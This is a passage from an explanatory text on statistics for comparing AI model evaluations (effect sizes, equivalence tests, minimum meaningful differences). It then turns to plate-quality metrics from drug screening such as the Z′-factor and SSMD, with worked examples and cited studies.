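In the example, d and d_z agree by coincidence. If the two models' answers have equal standard deviations and a correlation of r, then d_z = d/√[2(1 − r)], so the two measures are equal when r is 0.5, and in the example r is about 0.49. If B had correctly answered every question that A got right, plus 20 more, the scores would still be 70% and 80% and d would still be 0.23, but d_z would rise to 0.33. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) compared a specially trained model with its base model on 60 matched interviews, and the same ratings gave a d of 0.97 and a d_z of 0.77. Different people had graded the two transcripts in each pair, and their disagreements widened the spread of the differences.

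### Which standard deviation to divide by

The running example's d of 0.23 uses the standard deviation of single answers. An evaluator could also divide by the spread between repeated runs, between copies of a model trained from different random seeds, or between the different models on a ranking. Only the first row of this table comes from the running example, and the other standard deviations are assumed for illustration:

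| Standard deviation of | Size | Ten points divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 43 points | 0.23 |
| Different models on a ranking | 20 points | 0.5 |
| Copies trained from different seeds | 4 points | 2.5 |
| Repeated runs of one model | 2 points | 5 |

The right measure of spread depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether one run of B would nearly always beat one run of A on these questions needs the spread between runs. A developer who claims that a new training method is better needs the spread between seeds, because a single trained copy may have done well by chance. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compares ways of routing text through a model's sub-networks, trained one design from two seeds. The copies differed by 0.013 in loss (a measure of prediction error), with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.021, so the difference was statistically significant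 even though both copies had the same design.

The spread between models depends on which models the evaluator includes. A ten-point gap is minor on a ranking that runs from 10% to 90% but would be huge among leaders that score within two points of each other.

Changing the divisor can change which of two effects is larger. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Between English and Spanish, GPT-3.5 moved 2.1 units on the economic scale and GPT-4o moved 1.5 units on the social scale. Dividing by the standard deviation between models gives 4.2 for GPT-3.5 and 1.6 for GPT-4o, but dividing by the standard deviation between runs gives 3.4 and 4.4. The 4.2 is inflated because the models' English positions were close together on the economic scale.

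The spread of single answers can also mislead when scores are graded rather than right or wrong. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's ratings on a five-point personality scale had a standard deviation of 0.20 in English and 0.40 in Japanese. The same gap in raw ratings would give a d twice as large in English as in Japanese, only because the model's English answers varied less.

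### Small, medium and large

Jacob Cohen, who popularized d and h, suggested calling values of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. AI researchers often use these labels unchanged, as *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) does. But Lakens calls them arbitrary and thinks they are justified only when a finding is so new that there is nothing to compare it with. Lakens points out that an intervention that reliably reduced suicides would matter a great deal even with a d of 0.1.

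The labels fit AI evaluations badly. B's ten-point lead over A is "small" when measured against the spread of single answers. With A at 70%, B would have to score about 90% for h to reach "medium" and about 97% to reach "large". Few buyers would call a rise from 70% to 90% medium, since it removes two thirds of the errors. But if the evaluator divided the ten-point lead by the assumed spread between runs, the result would be six times the threshold for "large".

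A published example with 200 questions shows how far apart the figures can be. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked models to sort news articles into four categories, with and without worked examples in the prompt. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of a category's articles that a model finds with the share of its labels for that category that are correct. The last column below is a rough recalculation that treats the F1 scores as accuracies and divides the difference between them by the spread of single answers.

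| Model | Gain from examples | p-value | Reported d | Recalculated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 3.6 points | 0.23 | 1.70 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2 points | 0.12 | 2.14 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1 points | below 0.0001 | 10.98 | 0.80 |

On the study's scale, effects above 1.2 are "very large", yet two of the three effects that large were not statistically significant. This is implausible with 200 articles, because a d of 1.70 computed from the standard deviation of single answers would give a z of about 17. The reported values imply that the differences were divided by 0.02 to 0.03, which is close to the standard errors behind the study's confidence intervals. Dwivedi and Soni attribute the d of 10.98 partly to near-zero variance in Llama's results without examples. But Llama's F1 without examples was 0.53, and a model that is right about half the time has nearly the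 largest variance that right-or-wrong answers can have.

A difference divided by its standard error is a z-score, and it grows with the length of the test. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) uses such a ratio as an effect size when comparing multilingual models. Many of the ratios fell below 2 once the calculation treated the tested languages as a sample from a larger set. The ratio helps judge whether a lead would hold in other languages, but it does not measure how large the lead is.

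For right-or-wrong questions, it is therefore usually clearest to report the difference in percentage points along with both scores. If evaluators add a standardized effect, they should say which standard deviation they divided by and give its value, so that readers can convert the effect back to the original units.

### The smallest difference that matters

Whether an effect size is large or small depends on how much the difference matters. Researchers therefore choose a smallest effect size of interest, the smallest difference that would change a decision. In medicine, for example, the usual minimum on a 100 mm scale for lower back pain is 9 mm, because patients start to report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal" at that point, according to *Making 'null effects' informative*.

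Suppose switching from A to B is worthwhile only if B's true lead is more than 5 points. The paired 95% interval for the lead runs from about 4 to 16 points. It excludes zero, so there is good evidence that B is better, but it includes 5, so the test does not show that B is better by enough to justify switching. If the true lead is 10 points, the test would need about 600 questions to have an 80% chance of producing an interval entirely above 5.

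AI evaluators have justified their minimum differences in several ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this is about 0.2 standard deviations. Cohen labeled an effect of that size small, but his label has no direct link to what readers of a translation would notice. The paper's other reason, that human raters typically disagree by more than 3 points, is better, although an average over many texts can reliably show differences that individual raters miss. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points for a group of eight similar models, because another group was 30 to 48 points away. Five points is small compared with that gap, but a user choosing among the eight might still care about a 5-point difference. Both studies also report results for other margins, so readers can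 apply their own.

When no practical or theoretical minimum exists, *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This reflects the limits of the data, but it would let an evaluator with a short test treat a large difference as unimportant.

### Showing that two models are equal

A short test can miss a large difference, so a p-value above 0.05 does not show that there is no difference, though researchers often report it that way. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 papers in one psychology journal, almost always based only on a non-significant result. Dwivedi and Soni avoid this mistake, and estimate that reliably detecting gains of 4 to 5 points would take at least 700 articles.

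An equivalence test can show that the difference between two models is smaller than a chosen margin, though no sample can show that they are exactly equal. The common version uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. With a margin of 5 points, one test must reject the hypothesis that B leads by 5 points or more, and the other must reject the hypothesis that A does. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −5 and +5 points. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at one end. For A and B it runs from about 5 to 15 points, so the tests do not show that the models are equivalent.

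An evaluator who tests for both a difference and equivalence can find either one, both or neither. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found both for four models. Paired tests detected a gap between each model's scores in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the equivalence margin of 10. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each made ten attempts at a simulated network attack, and the results establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

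The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, 5 of 10 pairs of models were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all 10 were at 0.03 and 0.05. The study also included a model that performed measurably better than the rest, to check that the method could detect a difference. The 90% interval for its lead over the next-best model was 0.025 to 0.041, so even these two would count as equivalent at a margin of 0.05.

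#### Claims about compressed models

Developers often claim that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Compression usually means storing the model's numbers at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that compression had made little or no difference. None stated a margin in advance, and none came with question-level results for the relevant tasks. Singh concludes that readers cannot check the claims, not that any of them is false.

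Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between an original model and its compressed version on one task. The typical change in score was 2.2 points, but typically 12% of questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two versions got different questions right. Scores can be similar even when many answers change, because the changes can cancel out. An equivalence test on accuracy does not cover these changes, so a company that relies on particular answers would need to look at them as well.

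Most of the evaluations were too small to establish either a difference or equivalence. With an equivalence margin of 2 points, 5% of the comparisons involving older, community-made compressions established equivalence, 27% found a significant difference, and about 70% did neither. For newer compressions from one vendor, 17% established equivalence, 6% found a significant difference, and about 78% did neither.

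The number of questions needed depends on how often the two models disagree. If p_d is the share of questions that only one of them gets right, m is the margin and the models are truly equal in accuracy, then an equivalence test with 80% power needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × p_d / m².

A and B disagree on 20% of the questions. Two equally accurate models with that rate of disagreement would need about 690 questions for a margin of 5 points, and 4,300 for a margin of 2. Singh's tables give lower numbers because they use 0.842 in place of 1.282. The estimate can miss the margin on either side, which the formula in Lakens's primer accounts for, but 0.842 would be correct only if it could miss on one side. With Singh's numbers, the power is about 60% instead of the stated 80%. For example, Singh recommends 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU, but the correct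 number is about 3,000.

A convincing claim that two models are equal needs enough questions and a margin chosen before the test and justified by the intended use. The interval for the difference between the models' scores must also lie entirely inside that margin.

### A two-part rule fixed in advance

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, required both statistical evidence and a minimum effect, and set this rule before the main runs. The study examined rare, extremely toxic outputs. Two models can have the same average toxicity, and even the same average among their worst tenth of outputs, while extreme outputs become rarer more slowly for one model as toxicity increases. The tail index, ξ, describes this pattern, with higher values meaning that very extreme outputs are less rare.

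Zhou gave four open models 30,000 prompts each and scored the outputs with Detoxify, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. Two models would count as different in tail shape, measured by ξ, only if the 95% intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10. Before that comparison, the pair had to pass equivalence tests on average toxicity, both overall and in the worst tenth of outputs. The data also had to include at least 500 extreme outputs per model, fit the statistical model, and give stable estimates when the threshold for "extreme" changed slightly.

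None of the six pairs passed. Five failed the equivalence tests, so only Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B were similar enough to compare. Their estimates differed by 0.095, just below the minimum, and their intervals overlapped.

Less careful analyses would have produced several false findings from the same project:

- In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to Qwen's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.
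- Detoxify's scores cannot exceed 1, so highly toxic outputs piled up just below that limit and distorted the estimates. Values of ξ around 0.9 to 1.2 fell to about zero or slightly below after Zhou moved the scores to a scale without an upper limit and raised the threshold.
- At one of five thresholds, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B met both parts of the rule with a difference of 0.139, but the result disappeared at neighbouring thresholds.

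The failure of all six pairs is weaker evidence that the models have the same tail shape. Zhou chose the final threshold, the 99th percentile, after seeing the data. It leaves only about 300 extreme outputs per model, fewer than the protocol's own minimum of 500. In Zhou's simulations, even 500 extreme outputs per model detected a true difference of 0.20 only 61% of the time. The protocol has also never confirmed a real difference between language models, although it did detect sufficiently large differences in simulated data.

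A similar rule with a 5-point minimum would reject B's lead over A because the two models' separate intervals overlap, even though the lead is significant in the paired test. The second part of the rule is too lenient because it requires only that the observed gap exceed the minimum, and an observed gap of 10 points is compatible with a true gap of 4. Requiring the whole paired interval to lie above the minimum would fix both problems.

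## The Z′-factor and SSMD: pass criteria from drug screening

Significance tests and effect sizes describe the gap between two scores, but both assume that the test that produced the scores works. Drug-screening laboratories check this first by calculating how well the test separates positive from negative controls, and they discard the data if the separation is too small. Most use either the Z′-factor ("Z prime") or the strictly standardized mean difference (SSMD).

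### How a high-throughput screen works

Researchers use high-throughput screens to search thousands of substances for the few that have a wanted effect, such as blocking an enzyme. They first develop an assay, a test that measures the effect as a number, often the brightness of a fluorescent dye. Robots then run the assay on plates with 96, 384 or 1,536 small wells, usually with one test substance in each well. In the first round, researchers typically measure each substance once. They call the substances with strong readings "hits" and measure them again in a second round, two to four times each.

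*Hit Selection Using SSMD-Based Machine Learning Performance Metrics in High-Throughput Screening Assays* (Zhang, 2026) analyses a screen for human genes that affect the hepatitis C virus. The screen tested about 22,000 siRNAs, short strands of RNA that each silence a particular gene, on 97 plates of 384 wells. Each plate had 16 positive and 16 negative control wells.

Each plate needs its own controls because a fault can affect a single plate. A robot can miss a row, a batch of reagent can lose strength, and wells at the edge can dry out faster than those in the middle. If a whole plate is too dim, rescaling its readings partly corrects the problem, as *Analysis of cell-based RNAi screens* shows for four such plates in one dataset. But rescaling cannot fix a plate on which active and inactive substances give similar readings. Laboratories therefore calculate a quality score from each plate's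 control wells and reject the plates that fail. In the hepatitis C screen, 14 of the 97 plates failed. In an influenza study, *Nucleolar Relocalization of RBM14 by Influenza A Virus NS1 Protein*, the researchers discarded and repeated every plate whose SSMD was 3 or lower.

### The Z′-factor

The most widely used quality score comes from Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg (1999), in *A simple statistical parameter for use in evaluation and validation*:

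Z′ = 1 − 3(σp + σn) / |μp − μn|

Here μp and σp are the mean and standard deviation of the positive control wells, and μn and σn are those of the negative control wells. The separation band is the gap between the two means minus three standard deviations for each control, and Z′ is the band divided by the gap. About 99.7% of normally distributed readings fall within three standard deviations of their mean, so when Z′ is above zero, nearly all the positive readings are separated from nearly all the negative ones. The formula uses the absolute value of the gap because in many assays an active substance lowers the reading.

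*Snakebite drug discovery* (2024) used such an assay to look for drugs against an enzyme in snake venom. The positive control was marimastat, a drug known to block the enzyme, and the negative control was the solvent without the drug. Fluorescence averaged 21,354 with marimastat and 351,812 without it, and Z′ was 0.93. This means that three times the sum of the two standard deviations was 7% of the gap between the means. The gap was about 330,000, so the standard deviations must have added up to about 7,700.

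Z′ has a maximum of 1, which only an assay with no noise would reach, and no lower limit. By convention, an assay with a Z′ above 0.5 is excellent, one between 0 and 0.5 is usable, and one below 0 is unacceptable.

Zhang and colleagues also defined a Z-factor without the prime, which replaces one group of control wells with the test samples. *Facile high-throughput forward chemical genetic screening by in situ monitoring*, a plant-biology study, explains that laboratories use Z′ while developing an assay and Z to judge the screen itself. Most test substances do nothing, so their wells should look like untreated ones, and Z should be close to Z′. If Z is much lower, the substances or the way the robots handle them are adding noise that is absent from the control wells. Neither factor is the z-score of a significance test.

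Z′, like an effect size, does not grow as a laboratory adds control wells, but an estimate from few wells is imprecise. If a plate has a true Z′ of 0.5 and 16 wells of each control, the measured value will fall between about 0.37 and 0.63 95% of the time. A laboratory that accepts a plate at 0.52 and rejects one at 0.48 is therefore mostly responding to noise.

Repeating the test substances is different. If the laboratory averages n wells for every substance, and the errors in those wells are independent, the standard deviations that matter shrink by √n. The effective value is then

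Z′ for averages of n wells = 1 − (1 − Z′)/√n.

Averaging two wells per substance would raise an assay's Z′ from 0.3 to about 0.5, so a published Z′ is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was calculated from single wells or averages.

### What a mark of 0.5 requires

Suppose the two controls have the same standard deviation σ. The formula then becomes

Z′ = 1 − 6σ / |μp − μn|

and a Z′ of 0.5 requires a gap of 12 standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the means would misclassify about one control well in a billion.

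That is far stricter than necessary for telling the two controls apart, but a screen also has to find substances weaker than the positive control. At a Z′ of 0.5, a substance with half the positive control's effect lies six standard deviations from the inactive mean. If the laboratory counts any reading more than three standard deviations from that mean as a hit, it will almost always catch the substance. At a Z′ of 0, the same substance lies right at the three-standard-deviation threshold, so the laboratory will miss it half the time.

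This gives the 0.5 threshold a practical meaning, but laboratories rarely justify it that way. *Z′ Does Not Need to Be > 0.5* (Bar and Zweifach, 2020) reports that four chapters of the standard handbook, the *Assay Guidance Manual*, require this threshold without giving a reason.

### SSMD

The statistician Xiaohua Douglas Zhang, a different Zhang from the lead author of the 1999 paper, proposed SSMD in *A pair of new statistical parameters for quality control in RNA interference* (2007). It divides the gap between two means by the standard deviation of the difference between two random values, one from each group:

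SSMD = (μp − μn) / √(σp² + σn² − 2σpn)

The last term, σpn, is the covariance between the two values. It is zero when the wells are independent, which is the usual assumption for a plate, but it matters when the measurements come in pairs. When the groups are independent and have equal standard deviations, SSMD is Cohen's d divided by √2.

Zhang's 2007 paper also explains that the p-value of a t-test fails as a quality check because, with enough wells, even a poor assay gives a tiny p-value. For example, if a plate has 16 wells of each control and an SSMD of 1, then t is 4 and p is about 0.0004. But a randomly chosen positive control well would give a weaker reading than a randomly chosen negative control well about one time in six.

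The minimum SSMD for a plate to pass depends on how strong its positive control is, because a strong control should be easy to separate from the negative control. *High-throughput RNAi screen for essential genes and drug synergistic combinations* required an SSMD of at least 3 with a strong control. *Systematic high-content genome-wide RNAi screens of endothelial cell migration and morphology* required at least 1 with a moderate control, and rejected eight plates. Laboratories do not apply this rule consistently. *A dual druggable genome-wide siRNA and compound library screening approach* describes its positive controls as very strong but required an SSMD of only 2.

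The first two of these studies calculated SSMD separately for two positive controls and used the higher value to pass or fail each plate. This made sense in the first study, where some cell lines responded to only one of the controls, but it also gives every plate two chances to pass.

Some assays produce several readings per well, such as cell count, cell size and brightness. Zhang (2026), in *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination*, derives the weights that combine such readings into the score with the largest SSMD. If a laboratory chooses the weights and calculates SSMD from the same wells, the result is too high. Zhang gives a formula for the excess, which grows with the number of readings. With 16 wells of each control and ten readings that contain no real signal, the best combination would have an SSMD of about 1, enough to pass the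 threshold for a moderate control.

### Converting between SSMD, AUROC and Z′

SSMD has a direct interpretation as a probability. Let Yp be the reading of a random positive well and Yn that of a random negative one, and suppose both are normally distributed and independent. Their difference D = Yp − Yn is then also normal, with mean μp − μn and variance σp² + σn². The probability that the positive well has the higher reading is

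P(D > 0) = Φ[(μp − μn) / √(σp² + σn²)] = Φ(SSMD),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Statisticians call P(D > 0) the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". They count ties as half when readings can be equal. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the assay does no better than a coin toss, and an AUROC of 1 means that every positive reading exceeds every negative one. For assays in which active substances lower the reading, the same result holds with the sign reversed.

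SSMD also converts to Z′ if the two spreads are equal. The gap is then √2 × σ × SSMD, and substituting this into the formula for Z′ gives

Z′ = 1 − 6/(√2 × SSMD) = 1 − 4.24/SSMD.

| SSMD | Gap in standard deviations | AUROC | Z′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.84 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.977 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.9987 | −0.41 |
| 4.2 | 6 | 0.99999 | 0 |
| 7.1 | 10 | almost exactly 1 | 0.4 |
| 8.5 | 12 | almost exactly 1 | 0.5 |

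The two traditions therefore set very different standards. A plate with an SSMD of 3 passes the usual test for a strong control, but its Z′ is −0.41, which is conventionally labelled unacceptable. In the colorectal cancer screen that required an SSMD of 3, the reported average for plates that passed was 4.23 with the better-known positive control, which corresponds to a Z′ of about 0.

Unequal spreads change the conversion only moderately. The ratio of σp + σn to √(σp² + σn²) is largest when the spreads are equal and falls to 1 when one spread is zero. In that extreme case, Z′ = 1 − 3/SSMD, so a Z′ of 0.5 needs an SSMD of 6 instead of 8.5, and an SSMD of 4.23 still gives a Z′ of only 0.29.

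On a plate with an SSMD of 3, a threshold halfway between the control means would put 98.3% of each control's wells on the correct side. But a substance with half the positive control's effect would lie only 2.1 standard deviations from the inactive ones, and a threshold at three standard deviations would catch it about 19% of the time. An SSMD of 3 is therefore too low for finding weaker effects in single wells, though it may be enough for a laboratory that wants only effects about as strong as its positive control, or that plans to repeat its measurements.

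AUROC is a poor pass criterion for assays this clean because it barely changes between a Z′ of 0 and a Z′ of 0.5, although an assay at 0.5 is far better at detecting weak substances.

### Using SSMD to choose hits

Once a plate has passed, researchers can also calculate an SSMD for each test substance against the negative reference and select the substances with large values. Zhang (2008), in *Genome-wide screens for effective siRNAs through assessing the size of siRNA effects*, shows why this can be better than selecting by percent inhibition, which expresses a reading as a percentage of the gap between the controls. In one illustration, an siRNA on a noisy plate inhibits cell growth by 27% with an SSMD of 1.33, while another on a cleaner plate inhibits it by 20% with an SSMD of 3.54. Percent inhibition ranks the first siRNA higher even though its readings overlap much more with those of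 the negative control.

Laboratories often sort effects into classes by SSMD. *A Genome-Wide RNA Interference Screen Identifies a Role for Wnt/β-Catenin Signaling* lists ten, from "extremely weak" below 0.25 to "extremely strong" at 5 and above. Its boundaries of 1.28 for "moderate" and 1.645 for "fairly strong" correspond to AUROC values of 0.90 and 0.95. The researchers counted an siRNA as a hit if it reduced infection with an SSMD of −1.30 or lower.

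The best cut-off depends on which error is worse. Zhang (2008) calculated error rates for screens with one measurement per siRNA and about 300 reference wells per plate. With a cut-off between 1.4 and 1.8, fewer than 2.5% of siRNAs with no effect become hits, and the screen misses fewer than 5% of those with an SSMD of 3. With a cut-off between 1.9 and 2.1, the false-positive rate falls below 0.5%, but the share of missed siRNAs can reach almost 10%. The higher range suits a laboratory that can follow up only a few hits.

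*ZNStress*, a screen for compounds that reduce nerve-cell stress in zebrafish, measured this trade-off on control wells, using an SSMD calculated from medians. With a cut-off of −0.5, the screen detected about 95% to 97% of the positive control wells and rejected 85% to 93% of the negative ones. With a cut-off of −1.0, it detected about 80% of the positive wells but rejected 96.5% to 98% of the negative ones.

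The hit-selection paper of 2026 turns each substance's SSMD into an expected classification error. Sensitivity is the share of active readings that a threshold detects, and specificity is the share of inactive readings that it rejects. If both groups are normal with the same spread, the threshold that maximizes the sum of the two lies halfway between the means. Each mean is then SSMD/√2 standard deviations from the threshold, so that

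sensitivity = specificity = Φ(SSMD/√2).

If a laboratory instead fixes the specificity at a value Sp, the sensitivity is

Φ[√2 × SSMD − Φ⁻¹(Sp)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. An SSMD of 1.96 gives an AUROC of 0.975, a sensitivity and specificity of 0.917 at the halfway threshold, and a sensitivity of 0.792 if the specificity is 0.975.

In the hepatitis C screen, requiring an SSMD of at least 1.96 in either direction gave 269 hits that inhibited the virus and 793 that activated it. Requiring a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 at the halfway threshold gave 355 and 1,101. Fixing the specificity at 0.975 and requiring a sensitivity of 0.80 gave 260 and 748. These rules rank the siRNAs in the same order and differ only in their cutoffs.

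The formulas make the error rates easier to understand, but they add no information about an siRNA that the screen measured only once. Zhang has to assume that its readings would vary as much as those of the negative reference. Even if that were true and the reference were known perfectly, one measurement with an estimated SSMD of 1.96 would have a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 3.3, which corresponds to an AUROC from 0.72 to over 0.999. The plates that passed held roughly 19,000 siRNAs. If nearly all of them were inactive, a false-positive rate of 0.3% in each direction would still produce more than 50 false hits in each list. This is why a second round with replicates is needed.

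### Outliers and skewed data

Both Z′ and SSMD rely on means and standard deviations, which a single bad well can distort. Suppose the positive control wells average 100 and the negative ones average 0, each with a standard deviation of 5. Z′ is then 0.70. If the robot misses one of 16 positive wells and that well reads 0, their standard deviation rises to about 25 and Z′ falls almost to zero.

Robust versions replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median distance of the readings from their median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it equals the standard deviation for normal data. In the example, the robust Z′ would stay near 0.70.

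Whether that is an improvement depends on what caused the outlier. If someone scratched one control well, the robust value describes the plate better. If the robot misses one well in 16 everywhere, the same fault affects the test substances, and the robust value hides it. NanoTemper's *Statistical Foundations*, a guide from an instrument maker, recommends calculating both versions and treating a large difference as a sign of outliers.

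Some data are skewed even without outliers. Park and Khan (2020), in *GSSMD*, propose a measure that does not assume a normal distribution. They estimate the distribution of each control from a histogram and calculate how much the two distributions overlap:

GSSMD = ±(1 − overlap),

where the sign shows which group has the higher mean. It runs from −1 to 1, and Park and Khan set the pass mark at 0.95, or 5% overlap.

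In their simulations, they replaced a growing share of the positive samples with outliers. GSSMD settled near the share of outliers if the outliers were far enough away, while SSMD settled at values with no obvious meaning and Z′ changed sharply. With log-normal data, which have a long tail on one side, GSSMD passed when the difference was large enough, while Z′ and SSMD fell short of their usual thresholds of 0.5 and 3 at every setting.

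Much of this advantage comes from a lower pass mark. If both groups are normal with equal spreads, their means need to be only 3.9 standard deviations apart for an overlap of 5%, compared with 4.2 for an SSMD of 3 and 12 for a Z′ of 0.5. GSSMD also stays at 1 once the distributions no longer overlap, so it cannot distinguish a good assay from an excellent one. Park and Khan found that it gave no meaningful result on noisy data with ten or fewer samples and became stable above about 100. A typical plate has only 16 wells of each control, so a laboratory would need to pool several plates.

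### Strong controls and faults between the controls

The choice of positive control can change the Z′-factor more than any improvement to the assay. Suppose a laboratory is looking for drugs that kill 20% of a type of cell, and its positive control is a poison that kills all the cells. If Z′ is 0.5 with equal spreads, the poison lies 12 standard deviations from the negative control, but a drug that kills 20% lies only 2.4 away. A threshold at three standard deviations would miss such a drug almost three quarters of the time. If the laboratory used that drug as its positive control, the same assay would have a Z′ of −1.5.

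For the same reason, Z′ can make an assay for moderate effects look worse than it is. *Genome-wide RNAi screen for genes regulating glycolytic response to vemurafenib* notes that Z′ works poorly with moderately strong positive controls and accepts values above 0.1 for siRNA screens. In *High Content Analysis of Primary Macrophages Hosting Proliferating Leishmania Amastigotes*, Aulner, Danckaert and colleagues (2013) adjusted in the other direction, adding an intermediate threshold for Z′ because their controls had such strong effects.

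Researchers seeking a high score can also change the assay itself. Bar and Zweifach screened for compounds that stop a chemical called PDBU from binding to a protein. To get Z′ above 0.5, they used 100 nanomolar PDBU, far more than the few nanomolar needed to fill half the binding sites. This gave a strong signal, but a compound competing for those sites would have had to displace a large excess of PDBU. They suspect that the high concentration stopped them from finding such compounds, though they have not shown this.

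One remedy is to add a control of intermediate strength. The validation chapter of the *Assay Guidance Manual* tells laboratories to measure maximum, minimum and middle signals. The middle signal must have a standard deviation of no more than 20 on a scale where the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 100. Its average must also be stable enough that a substance's apparent potency changes no more than twofold between plates or days. These requirements cover the part of the range where many useful substances would fall.

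Controls placed only in the outer columns may not reveal a fault in the middle of the plate, so test wells can be bad even when the controls are good. For this reason, the manual's layout alternates the three signals across the columns and rotates them over three plates, so that every position holds each signal once. In one example, the average reading rises from 10.6 in the first column to 13.8 in the tenth, a drift of 26% of the overall mean. The manual treats drift below 20% as insignificant, so this assay needs investigation regardless of its Z′.

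Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *mQC*, tested how well Z′ identifies poor data in screens of drug combinations, which test each pair of drugs at various doses in a small grid of wells. Nine experts rated 133 such grids as good, medium or bad. The Z′ of the plates did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.26). Among plates with a Z′ of at least 0, the bad grids had lower values than the others, but half of the good grids still fell within the range of the bad ones. About 85% of the screens in their wider dataset had a Z′ above 0.5. They recommend still requiring a Z′ above 0.5 and adding a check on the grids, using a model trained to reproduce the experts' ratings.

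### The dispute over the 0.5 mark

Laboratories disagree on the minimum Z′. Harvard's ICCB-Longwood Screening Facility calls 0.5 "the absolute minimum" and considers an assay good only above 0.7. The University of Arizona's *Assay Readiness / Zprime* requires 0.5 for biochemical assays but accepts 0.4 for assays in living cells, which usually vary more. The validation chapter of the *Assay Guidance Manual* also uses 0.4, treating this as comparable to a signal window of 2. The signal window divides the separation band by the standard deviation of the maximum signal, whereas Z′ divides it by the gap. With equal spreads and single wells, a signal window of 2 requires a gap of 8 standard deviations and corresponds to a Z′ of 0.25, so the manual's signal-window option is less strict than its Z′ option.

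Bar and Zweifach argue that a fixed cut-off of 0.5 keeps laboratories from running useful screens, especially in living cells. They doubt that Zhang and colleagues meant it as a cut-off in 1999, because their paper mentioned successful screens with values from 0.2 to 0.6. A misprint may have added to the confusion. The paper called assays with values between 0 and 0.5 "double" assays, and Oldenburg confirmed in a 2018 email that the word should have been "doable".

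Their first piece of evidence is a power calculation. It assumes equal spreads, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 80% power. The weakest effect that the assay can then detect, as a share of the positive control's effect, is

(3.09 + 0.84) × (1 − Z′)/6.

This is about 7% at a Z′ of 0.9, 33% at 0.5 and 59% at 0.1, so a poor assay can still find strong substances.

Their second piece of evidence is a simulated library of 40,000 compounds, of which about half had no effect and about 100 inhibited the target by more than 50%. For each value of Z′, they added the matching amount of noise to every compound's true effect and repeated this 100 times. They then looked for the hit threshold at which 80% of the selected compounds truly inhibited the target by at least 50%, and counted how many of all such compounds in the library the screen had found. They also repeated the simulation with more noise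 at the negative control than at the positive one.

| Z′ | Hit threshold, equal spreads | Share found, equal spreads | Hit threshold, negative control 10 times as variable | Share found, negative control 10 times as variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 49% | 100% | 50% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 84% | 58% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 59% | 72% | 71% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 58% | 90% | 24% |
| 0 | 72% | 53% | 98% | 17% |

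With equal spreads, even an assay with a Z′ of 0 found about half of the strong compounds. The screen selected 74 compounds, of which 59 were truly strong, and missed 53 other strong ones. Bar and Zweifach consider this better than not running the screen and finding none. They recommend that laboratories with a Z′ below 0.5 use the simulation to choose a stricter hit threshold. They also recommend that these laboratories justify the screen by the importance of the target and the lack of a better assay.

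The simulation also shows that Z′ alone cannot predict how well a screen will perform. At a Z′ of 0.1, the share of strong compounds found falls from 58% to 24% when most of the noise is at the negative control. Nearly all the compounds in a library have little or no effect, so they are measured at the noisy end of the range, and a stricter threshold is needed to keep them from being counted as hits. Z′ adds the standard deviations of the two controls and cannot show which is larger, so laboratories should report both standard deviations.

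The exact percentages depend on the mix of strong and weak compounds in the simulated library, and nobody can observe the true mix in a real screen. Bar and Zweifach expect the mix to make little difference when comparing assays, but they did not test other libraries. A library with fewer strong compounds would need a stricter threshold to keep 80% of its hits genuine, and the screen would then miss a larger share of the strong compounds.

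A strict minimum also has practical advantages. The Harvard facility bases its minimum on experience, and says that real screens rarely match the quality of pilot runs with controls. An assay that scores 0.5 in the pilot may score much less over weeks of screening, so a high minimum leaves a margin. A laboratory would also find it harder to excuse a weak assay under a fixed minimum than if it could justify the assay in writing, especially after spending months developing it.

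AZoLifeSciences' *Quality of lab procedures has a big impact on discovery of* (2020) reports evidence that higher-quality assays have higher hit rates. Lloyd reviewed published enzyme screens and identified 75 examples of hits that went on to the next stage of drug discovery. The average hit rate was 0.22% at a Z′ of 0.65 and 0.83% at a Z′ of 0.8. This supports improving an assay beyond the minimum, but it is weak evidence for a cut-off at 0.5, since both values are above it. Differences between the targets may also explain part of the gap, because an enzyme that is easy to measure could also be easy to block. The review selected screens that had produced usable hits, so it cannot show how often lower-quality screens fail.

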